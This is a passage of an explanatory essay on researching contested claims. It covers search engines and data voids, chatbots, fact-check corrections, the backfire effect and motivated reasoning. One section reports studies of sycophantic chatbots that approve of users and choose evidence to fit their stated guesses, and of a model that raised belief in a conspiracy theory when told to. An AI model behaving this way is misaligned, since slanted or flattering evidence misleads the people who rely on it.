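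The main weakness of these experiments is their standard of truth, a panel of fact-checkers who often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would have stayed the same if any one fact-checker had changed their rating, searching still increased belief in false articles, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments. Some of the participants' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with a divided panel. The participants also had no training in techniques such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about its publisher. The results are therefore evidence against simply telling people to search, which is much less than some media literacy courses teach.

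### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues think that searching misled people because of data voids, which occur when there is little reliable material on a search term and unreliable pages fill the results. Data voids can form when low-quality sites copy each other's stories, use distinctive phrases, and encourage readers to search for those phrases. Reliable outlets often ignore the story or describe it in other words, and fact-checkers take days or weeks to publish, if they cover it at all.

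In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded the top ten Google results they saw. The researchers rated the sites using NewsGuard, whose journalists grade news sites for reliability. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. An unreliable site was therefore a sign that the article was false, and people who recognised it as unreliable should have become more suspicious. Instead, people whose results were at least 10% unreliable were more likely to believe a false article than people who didn't search (*d* = 0.29).

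People whose results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than those who hadn't searched (*d* = 0.01). The plug-in evidence can't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because the people who got them had typed different search terms and may have differed in other ways.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the search. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The article itself was often among the results, but excluding it still left a gap of 57% to 18%. People who scored lower on digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

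One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. People who copied the article's phrase were in effect searching for pages by people who already believed the story.

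When sites copy a story from each other, the copies are about equally likely to appear whether the story is true or false, so five such pages are hardly better evidence than one.

Severe data voids are rare. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran each one on Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Their software classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids. Queries that people urge each other to look up may well return worse results than average, so the share among everyday searches could be even lower. Aslett and colleagues measured a much milder and more common problem, a single unreliable link among the top ten results.

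A searcher who lands in a data void may get no warning. Google used to place a banner above some results warning that they might not be reliable, but it appeared for at most 0.021% of the queries. It never appeared when someone restricted a search to one site, such as a search for "deep state" on the conspiracy site Infowars. In August 2024 the banners stopped appearing in the data Robertson and colleagues were collecting, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed. Many queries that had once triggered the banner still returned low-quality sites.

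### Searches that correct a false belief

Two experiments in Japan gave the opposite result. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) tested whether searching online changed belief in the claim that more than 20% of welfare recipients are Zainichi Koreans (long-term Korean residents of Japan). The true figure is about 1.7%. Participants spent five to ten minutes checking the claim, while a control group checked an unrelated claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of those who had looked up the claim about Koreans believed it, compared with 37.9% of the control group.

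Searching cut belief from about 50% to 26% among people who felt coldly towards South Korea, who were the most inclined to believe the claim. It made no difference among those with warmer feelings. A second experiment, with 2,189 people, tried to provoke bias by telling one group to look for information that was "as agreeable as possible". Belief in that group fell by almost 15 points, compared with 10 points in the group told to be objective and 7 in the group given the original instructions. It is hard to know how people interpreted the instruction to find agreeable information, but it didn't lead them to confirm the claim.

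The search also made people's feelings towards Koreans slightly colder on average, even as they became less likely to believe the claim. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the colder feelings to the hostile material people came across while looking for the facts.

These experiments also have limits. They tested only one claim, and about half of the people recruited for the first experiment didn't finish it, though those who did were similar across groups.

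Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, also found that searching helped, but on weaker evidence. They showed 106 people in Switzerland a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines and then let them search the internet for as long as they liked, about 17 minutes on average. People's attitudes to vaccination became more favourable afterwards, whatever they had believed before. But because everyone searched, we can't tell how much of the video's influence would have worn off anyway. Only 14 participants were unvaccinated, too few to say much about sceptics.

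The searches that Kessler and Humprecht recorded in November 2021 show why a slanted search needn't mislead. Among the queries that mentioned vaccination, 41% were worded negatively, but only 10% of the websites people opened were negative about it. About 8% of the sites contained completely false claims. Health agencies and newspapers had by then published a great deal on vaccines, so even a loaded question brought up mostly neutral pages.

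The age of a claim doesn't explain the conflict with Aslett and colleagues' findings, since their participants did no better with articles that were several months old. Wide coverage of the subject wasn't enough for searching to help either, as the COVID-19 experiment showed. Searching seems to help when a reliable source has addressed the specific claim in words a searcher would use. The Japanese government publishes the share of welfare recipients who are Korean, and most participants said a neutral, factual site was the most informative. The central claim of a news article is often vaguer, and the professional fact-checkers had trouble with it themselves. The egg eater is in a fairly good position, because reliable organisations have written about eggs and heart disease. If she instead searches for a striking phrase from a post a friend shared, her position is closer to that of the people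 who searched for "engineered famine".

### Researching with a chatbot

Many people now put such questions to a chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted just after the 2024 British general election, in which about 13% of eligible voters said they had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote. The paper also reports experiments on how such research affects people's beliefs.

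In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four subjects, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two subjects they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

In one study, researching with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe true statements more and false ones less. The two methods worked equally well, differing by only 0.02 on a scale where the gain from research was 0.26. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20. This is further evidence that searching can correct people's beliefs, in this case on four well-covered subjects.

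Other experiments have had similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* compared ChatGPT, Google and no help in two American surveys on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help, and about as much as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than voters who used a digital version of the guide, and were less overconfident. Much of the chatbot's success may be due to its reliable source.

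These findings don't show that chatbots remove the effect of a one-sided question. Participants researched subjects or statements that the researchers had set, but someone with her own question can still ask a chatbot for the health benefits of eggs. The GPT-3.5 study suggests that she will come away with a more favourable view of eggs than if she had asked about the risks.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

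A chatbot can also respond to the opinions that people reveal. Chatbots commonly agree with users and flatter them, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The study looked at personal conduct, but sycophancy could do more harm in research.

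*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically how a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a perfect Bayesian. Suppose 100 people each consider theories A and B equally likely, and A is in fact true. Each piece of evidence points to A 80% of the time if A is true, and 20% of the time if B is true. If an honest chatbot gives each person one piece of evidence drawn from the real world, their average confidence in A rises from 50% to 68%.

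A sycophantic chatbot asks each of 100 people to guess whether theory A or theory B is true, then draws its evidence as if that guess were correct. About 50 people guess A, and their average confidence in A rises to 68%. The other 50 guess B, and their average confidence in A falls to 32%. The average over all 100 is still 50%, so as a group they have learned nothing. After many more rounds, almost everyone will be nearly certain of the theory they first guessed. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's evidence doesn't depend on what they told it.

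Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task. This time the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot (GPT-5.1) their guess at the rule and how confident they were, and the chatbot, rather than the participants, chose the next set of numbers. The chatbot's instructions differed across five groups, but every set was meant to follow the true rule.

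| How the chatbot chose its sets or behaved | Share who found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would typically see a sequence like 8, 10, 12. In effect, the chatbot was running positive tests for them, which don't work in this puzzle.

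The random sets were useful mainly because they showed people that they were wrong. Most of that group still failed to find the rule, but they no longer felt sure of their guesses. They were also the most likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. A number puzzle with nothing at stake may also be a poor guide to how chatbots handle a health question, where they can draw on a large body of published evidence. Still, a chatbot can't tailor its evidence to a guess it hasn't been given. The egg eater would probably do better to ask what research has found about eggs and heart disease than to say she thinks eggs are fine and ask whether she is right.

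Experiments on political opinions have had mixed results on how much sycophancy matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. But when Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, people learned which statements were true and which were false just as well as with the ordinary version.

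Both results can be right, because a chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Rathje and colleagues attributed the hardening of attitudes to a one-sided choice of facts. Someone who learns several true facts that all favour her side could do well on a test of true and false statements and still become more sure of her opinion than the evidence as a whole justifies. Luettgau and colleagues also looked for changes in extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, which would miss anyone who became more extreme on the side where they began.

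Users may find it hard to notice the problem. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

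## Does contrary evidence change minds or harden them?

In experiments, people who saw evidence against their view usually shifted a little towards the evidence, even when they rated it as poor. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists thought that such evidence often makes people surer of what they already believed. That idea rests largely on one famous experiment, which was earlier and less well designed than the ones that found the small shift. Its results hold up much better than the conclusion people drew from them.

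### The death penalty experiment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

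One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared pairs of neighbouring states where only one had it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so a preference for one method couldn't explain which study students preferred.

The students first read a card that gave only a study's result, and rated how far it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read a second card that described the method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated the change in their views. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

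Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each rated the study that agreed with their view as better done, a pattern called biased assimilation. Supporters rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated the study that found no effect 1.8 points higher.

The two sides also reported moving apart. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. At first, when the students had read only the results, both sides reported shifting towards whatever each study had found. Once they had read the details and criticisms, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points towards the death penalty. The criticisms seem to have given them reasons to dismiss it.

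Lord and colleagues concluded that showing the same mixed evidence to both sides of a dispute may widen the disagreement, which is attitude polarization.

### What happens when researchers repeat it

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 online volunteers, using the 1979 materials with updated dates. This was part of a larger experiment reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). The table shows how strongly each group favoured its own side on the original scale.

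| | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the agreeing study as better done by | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Rated the agreeing study as more convincing by | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Reported a shift towards their own side of | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

So the results are real, and they aren't limited to Stanford students in the 1970s. Guess and Coppock object to how Lord and colleagues interpreted them, for two reasons.

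The first is that the students reported their own change of mind, rather than giving their opinions before and after for comparison. A supporter of capital punishment who has just explained in writing why the study against deterrence is flawed may well say that she feels more strongly than before, even if her opinion is the same as last week. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies in which people said they had polarized over capital punishment but not over affirmative action. Comparing opinions measured before and after showed no polarization. Guess and Coppock know of no replication that has found polarization by measuring opinions this way.

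Some people's views do harden. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people moved from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, and called this outcome real but infrequent. They distinguished it from cases where people with no particular opinion form a moderate one, which also counts as moving away from the middle but only means that people have worked out what they think.

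### The missing control group

The second objection is that Lord and colleagues had no control group. All 48 students read the same two studies, so the researchers could compare only supporters with opponents, who already differed at the start. If thinking and writing about the death penalty makes people surer of their opinion whatever they have read, the experiment would have produced the same result even if the evidence had no effect. Kuhn and Lao's data suggest that simply engaging with the subject is what moves people in such experiments.

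To find out what evidence does, researchers have to randomly assign people to see different evidence. Measuring opinions before and after isn't enough. Using balanced evidence doesn't help either, because someone who takes both studies seriously and someone who ignores both should end up roughly where they started.

Guess and Coppock ran an experiment with 686 people who had clear views on the death penalty. Each person read two reports on whether it deters crime, randomly assigned to be both for deterrence, both against it, both inconclusive, or a mixture. They then rated their belief in deterrence from 1 to 7. The average was 3.27 among people who read two reports against deterrence, 3.69 among those who read one of each, and 4.13 among those who read two for it. After adjusting for initial views, the people who read two reports for deterrence rated their belief about one point higher than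 those who read two against it, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

Support for the death penalty itself moved less. The same difference in evidence shifted supporters by 0.68 points and opponents by 0.23, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Many people favor or oppose the death penalty for moral reasons that don't depend on murder rates, so a new belief about deterrence needn't change their position.

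Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favour of a higher wage raised the minimum wage that proponents thought right by about $1.40 an hour, and opponents by about $0.60. Seeing two against it lowered the wage proponents thought right by $1.70, and opponents by $0.70.

The other experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in the weeks after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence seems likely to harden opinion at such a time, if it ever does. Support for stricter gun laws was 69% among people who saw no evidence, 72% among those who saw a graph suggesting that strict laws go with fewer gun deaths and injuries, and 62% among those who saw a graph suggesting the reverse.

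Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge they can't rule out that these averages hide a minority whose views hardened. But if many people had hardened while others softened, opinions should have become more spread out among those who saw evidence, and they didn't. Guess and Coppock also found no convincing signs that people with extreme views, supporters of either political party, or people who cared a lot about the issue moved away from the evidence.

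### Rating a study as poor and still learning from it

Bayes' rule shows how people can call a study unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion. Suppose the egg eater, who starts at 4 to 1 that eggs are harmless, thinks the study that found harm is weak. She treats its result as one and a half times as likely if she is wrong, rather than three times. Her odds fall to 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1, so her confidence that eggs are harmless drops from 80% to 73% even though she would rate the study poorly.

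Uneven ratings could still drive people apart. Suppose she also reads an equally good study that found no harm, and gives that one its full weight of 3. Together the two studies take her odds from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1, or 89%. Her neighbour, who started at 20%, gives full weight to the study that found harm and half as much to the one that didn't, and ends at 11%. Each study moved both of them in the right direction, yet they end up further apart than they started.

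In the death penalty experiment, people rated disagreeable evidence lower, but there is little sign that they learned less from it. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by 0.12. Opponents moved 0.31 points for each report in favour and 0.20 for each report against. Both sides therefore responded more to the evidence they disagreed with. This may be partly because supporters were already near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, which left them less room to move further in those directions.

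Even if two groups do move in opposite directions, they may not be biased. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that unbiased evaluation of the evidence can produce polarization when people bring different background knowledge to the same finding. Suppose a study funded by egg producers reports a very small rise in heart disease. Someone who has learned to expect such studies to hide most of the harm will become more worried. Someone who trusts the study, and had feared a large rise, will be relieved. An experimenter who recorded only that the two had moved apart could not tell whether bias was the cause.

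### The backfire effect

Some researchers thought that correcting a specific false belief could be even riskier than presenting evidence on a disputed question, because the correction might strengthen the belief. Psychologists call this the backfire effect. The best-known example comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Volunteers read mock news articles, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Some versions of that article included a correction stating that no such weapons had been found. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that the weapons had been found.

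In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for more cases of backfire. They tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. The issues included polarized ones on which one would expect backfire, but no correction reliably caused it. Guess and Coppock, however, count one backfire in 36 attempts in this research. They add that Wood and Porter tried and failed to reproduce the original finding about Iraq.

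A few backfire results have held up better. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who disliked vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same in 2015. These results concern what people intended to do rather than what they believed. Someone can accept that one objection to a vaccine is false while being reminded of her others. Another researcher found that some messages about climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans.

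The backfire effect probably became better known than it deserved because evidence for and against it accumulates unevenly. Guess and Coppock point out that an experiment can show that people's views sometimes harden, but not that they never do. Findings of hardening are also more surprising, which makes them easier to publish and remember. Backfire seems to be rare, and the fear of causing it is not a good reason to withhold a correction.

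### Do corrections work for scientific claims?

Corrections can fail without backfiring. People often keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning after someone has corrected it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes this pattern, known as the continued influence effect. Researchers disagree about how much of a false belief a correction removes, and have disagreed most sharply over science.

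In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of 205 effects from experiments with nearly 61,000 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was *d* = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.06 to 0.43). After they corrected some coding errors, the average fell to 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26).

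Chan and Albarracín's average is misleading because it pools two effects with opposite signs. Suppose people normally rate the claim that eating ants cures COVID at 30 out of 100, raise their rating to 70 after reading invented evidence for it, and lower it to 50 after a correction. The correction effect is the 20 points by which belief fell, and the persistence effect is the 20 points by which it remains above its starting point. Chan and Albarracín counted the first as positive and the second as negative, so the average in this example is zero, even though the correction undid half of the increase.

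The ant example follows one by the psychologist Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, who also compared the method to judging a diet. If someone wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, the method would average the five pounds lost with the five still to lose and make the diet look useless, even though it partly worked. When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect in Chan and Albarracín's corrected data, the average correction effect was 0.48 and the average persistence effect was 0.39, both clearly different from zero. Taken at face value, this means that corrections removed slightly more than half of the false belief. But the two averages came from different experiments, and Simmons warned readers not to cite either number because the experiments behind each were too unlike one another.

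Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They also found that 35% of the papers they checked cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had never claimed this. They take debunking a claim to mean getting rid of it, and a pooled figure of zero means the correction removed as much of the false belief as it left behind. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, so pooling let them use all the data. They also pointed to signs that publication bias had kept out experiments in which corrections failed, as well as experiments in which false beliefs faded easily. They argued that pooling the two effects balanced these distortions.

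Publication bias is a valid concern. The meta-analysis puts the correction effect alone at 0.39, and if failed corrections often go unpublished, the true value is probably lower. Pooling doesn't fix this, because the pooled result doesn't measure whether a correction helps, which is what most readers want to know. A pooled figure near zero means only that a correction removes about half of the false belief.

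Chan and Albarracín also reread the 52 papers that Butler and colleagues had checked, and counted only six that wrongly called corrections ineffective. The count was low partly because they excused papers that used the word "debunking", such as one in which debunking was called rarely effective at best. Few readers would notice the distinction between debunking and correction. In a 2025 chapter, Albarracín and her co-authors wrote that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance", which is true only of the pooled figure.

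Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) independently reran the original analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and got the same main result, with some discrepancies in the additional checks. This rules out a simple computing mistake, but the dispute was not about the calculations.

Both sides can accept that corrections of scientific claims partly work. They seem to work less well than corrections in general. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracín and colleagues found effect sizes above 1 for those. The 2023 meta-analysis also found that corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the subject wasn't politically divisive. Simply telling someone that a claim is false is therefore a poor test of whether she will change her mind.

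### How far people move, and for how long

An effect of 0.39 means that, about 61% of the time, a random person who has seen a correction will believe the false claim less than a random person who hasn't. The effect was similar in the death penalty experiment, where the beliefs of people who read two reports in favour of deterrence and people who read two against differed by about half a standard deviation. These changes are modest, and a single article will rarely turn a believer into a sceptic. But Bayes' rule wouldn't usually require it to, since even one good study against her view should leave the egg eater on the same side.

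The source and length of a correction seem to matter. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports experiments in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in which brief corrections by other social media users had only small effects, and adding a link to a fact-check made little difference. The order of a correction's parts may matter less. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the facts before and after the false claim. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* describes two preregistered experiments with 1,046 people, the first on myths about cancer. Corrections worked well, but the sandwich worked no better than a version that began with the myth.

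The effects also fade. Guess and Coppock questioned people again at least ten days after the minimum wage and death penalty experiments and found the same but smaller changes of opinion. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders about accuracy made corrections last noticeably longer. Someone doing her own research may therefore benefit from writing down what changed her mind, because she may otherwise drift back to her old view without finding a reason to.

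All these experiments gave people evidence they might never have looked for, and presented it calmly. Guess and Coppock suspect that people respond worse when opponents are insulting each other. The results show how people respond to contrary evidence they read in fairly neutral conditions, roughly like reading alone at home, but not how they respond in an argument with a relative.

Larger and longer-lasting changes have come from conversations with AI systems that answer a person's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with people who discussed something unrelated, and the drop was just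 as large two months later. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts. This suggests that the evidence reduced belief, rather than the model's patience or politeness.

The same method can also spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and colleagues had people talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. When told to use only accurate information, it made a much weaker case for the theory.

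## Do people reject evidence because they dislike it, or because they already believe otherwise?

People tend to rate a study as weaker when they disagree with its conclusion, as both sides did in the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They may do this because they don't want the conclusion to be true, or because they have good reasons to think it is false and reasonably infer that the study is probably flawed. Both explanations predict much the same ratings, so psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell them apart.

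### Wishes and expectations

Kunda's 1990 paper made the best-known case that people's wishes influence what they conclude, provided that they can justify the conclusion they want. People may want to reach an accurate conclusion, a particular one, or, often, both. Wanting a particular conclusion might make someone look harder for flaws in a study she dislikes than in one she likes.

The rival account is that people reason sensibly from different prior beliefs. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) gives an early example of the dispute, which concerned why people often credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. This could be wounded pride, but people also don't expect to fail, and it is reasonable to look for an unusual cause for an unexpected result.

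In principle, the two explanations are easy to tell apart. A woman who hates eggs might eat them only because her doctor told her to, and be fairly sure that they are harmless. A study that finds eggs harmful would surprise her but also please her. If she dismisses it, she must be relying on what she already believes, but if she readily accepts it, her wishes are probably influencing her.

What people want to be true usually matches what they believe, especially in politics. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed research on why Americans of different parties disagree about climate change. They concluded that the evidence fits motivated reasoning no better than it fits the theory that people try to be accurate but differ over what counts as credible.

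### How a fair-minded person can distrust an unwelcome study

Suppose two people read a study that finds that eating eggs daily is harmful. One, the believer, was 90% sure beforehand that it is harmless. The other, the doubter, thought there was only a 10% chance of that. Neither cares which answer is true. They agree that the study has a 50% chance of being reliable, that a reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unreliable one is right 50% of the time.

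For each person, the table divides 1,000 hypothetical cases according to what that person believes and counts those in which the study would find harm.

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs harmless, study reliable | 45 | 5 |
| Eggs harmless, study unreliable | 225 | 25 |
| Eggs harmful, study reliable | 45 | 405 |
| Eggs harmful, study unreliable | 25 | 225 |
| Total | 340 | 660 |

Eggs are harmless in 270 of the believer's 340 cases, so her confidence that they are harmless should fall from 90% to 79%. The study is reliable in only 90 of the 340, so her trust in it should fall from 50% to 26%. Eggs are harmless in 30 of the doubter's 660 cases, so his confidence that they are harmless should fall from 10% to 5%. The study is reliable in 410 of the 660, so his trust in it should rise to 62%.

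They now disagree sharply about how good the study is, yet both have moved towards its conclusion and neither has made an error. Each multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio, 3/7, so their priors did not affect how much weight they gave the study. If it had found eggs harmless, the believer would have ended up 62% confident in it. A psychologist who asked her to rate two studies that differed only in their results would therefore see biased assimilation.

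She does make an error if she uses her new opinion of the study to decide how much it should count. If she goes back to her starting point of 90% and treats the study as having a 26% chance of being reliable, she will end at 85% instead of 79%. This is the double counting that Kahan calls confirmation bias. An observer can't tell from her low opinion of the study whether she has made this mistake. They would need to know how far her belief moved and how far it should have.

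### When the same evidence drives sensible people apart

In this example the two people had to move in the same direction, because they agreed that even an unreliable study was no worse than a coin toss. People can move in opposite directions if they disagree about what the evidence means, as with the study funded by egg producers.

Suppose a campaign website, rather than a study, claims that eggs are harmful. Both people think the site is right 90% of the time if it is honest and 20% of the time if it is not, but the believer gives it a 20% chance of being honest and the doubter gives it 80%. After reading the claim, the believer goes from 90% to 95% sure that eggs are harmless, and the doubter drops from 10% to 3%. Each has reasoned correctly from what they thought of the site. The believer becomes more confident because she thinks the site is usually wrong, which is a reasonable view of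 some propaganda but rarely of a scientific study. A study that she merely thinks is poor should barely change her belief.

Bayes' rule also implies that people can't expect their reading to make them more confident on average. Before opening the study, the believer can work out that it has a 34% chance of finding harm, which would lower her confidence to 79%, and a 66% chance of finding none, which would raise it to about 95%. The average is exactly 90%, her starting confidence. If she expected the study to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

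In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people polarize predictably and that the usual psychological explanations are largely true, but denies that this polarization is irrational. His view requires rejecting part of the standard Bayesian theory. In one of his examples, someone tosses a coin and shows Haley a string of letters and gaps. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make a word. If it landed tails, no word fits. Haley has seven seconds to look, and then says how confident she is that the coin landed heads.

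Dorst argues that the evidence is easier to assess when the coin lands heads and there is a word to find. On average, a person's confidence in heads should therefore rise a lot after heads and fall only a little after tails, so she can expect to end up above 50%.

The standard reply is that failing to find a word is also evidence. Suppose Haley knows she spots the word half the time when there is one. If she finds it, she should be certain of heads. If she doesn't, her confidence in heads should drop to one in three. She will find a word in a quarter of all tosses, so her average confidence is still 50%. Dorst rejects this reply, but the online response *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends it.

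Checking a study for mistakes is a similar task. A serious flaw is obvious once someone has found it, but a person who finds none may wonder whether she missed something. If she checks only the studies she disagrees with, she will find reasons to dismiss those studies but not the others. On the standard view, she should become more confident in each study she checks and finds no flaw in, and she should remember that she never checked the rest. Dorst's argument excuses her only to the extent that she can't tell how much finding no flaw should reassure her.

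### Fifty-one experiments on politics

Much of the research on this question uses politics, where people have strong wishes as well as strong beliefs. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with over 18,000 participants in total. In each, people judged information that suited either their own politics or the other side's but was otherwise as similar as possible. Some experiments changed a study's result, as Lord and colleagues had, and others changed who supported a proposal. In a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, for example, Democrats and Republicans both liked the same welfare policy better when told that their own party in Congress supported it.

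On average, people judged information more favourably when it suited their politics (*r* = 0.245, or a *d* of about 0.5 by the usual conversion). The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate survey of 951 people, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party as much more biased than their own.

The effect varied widely between studies, and Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from about zero to 0.49. The average effect was also about half as large in the nine unpublished studies (0.14) as in the 42 published ones (0.27), so the published average is probably too high.

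Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the original researchers had picked topics on which liberals and conservatives would look equally biased, so the experiments were a poor test of which side is more biased. They also denied that the experiments measured irrational bias. In their view, it is rational to judge new information partly by what one already believes, and it makes no sense to call a judgement biased without a standard of accuracy to compare it with.

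Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). They pointed out that few of the experiments were designed to compare the two sides, and that the topics included many of the most contentious in American politics, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They said they had anticipated the charge about rationality. They had excluded experiments that measured only people's opinions after reading, because prior beliefs should affect those opinions, and kept experiments that asked people to judge the information itself. Like Kahan, they argued that someone who judged information only by whether it fitted her beliefs could never discover that she was wrong.

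That is true, but the egg example shows that asking people to rate the information doesn't solve the problem. The believer and the doubter rate the same study very differently, even though neither judges it only by its fit with their beliefs and both remain open to correction. Baron and Jost have the stronger argument about general ratings of a study's quality.

As further evidence, Ditto and colleagues described results like these to 401 people, and more than 90% called them biased. That shows most people share the researchers' intuition, but not that the intuition is right. They also gave examples that are much harder to explain by priors, such as people accepting an unclear mark on a ballot paper as a valid vote for their own candidate but not for an opponent. Believing that your candidate is better is no reason to read the mark differently. But in the meta-analysis, the ballot experiment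 had an effect of only 0.04 among 100 students, which is indistinguishable from zero. A better example is an experiment in which 200 people watched the same video of a protest and were more likely to see intimidation if they opposed the cause (*r* = 0.37).

Ditto and colleagues conceded that people judging an unfamiliar policy can reasonably take some guidance from a party they trust. This could explain much of the result in Cohen's welfare experiment and similar experiments. Just over half of the 51 experiments changed the source of the information rather than its content.

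### Rating a study before knowing its result

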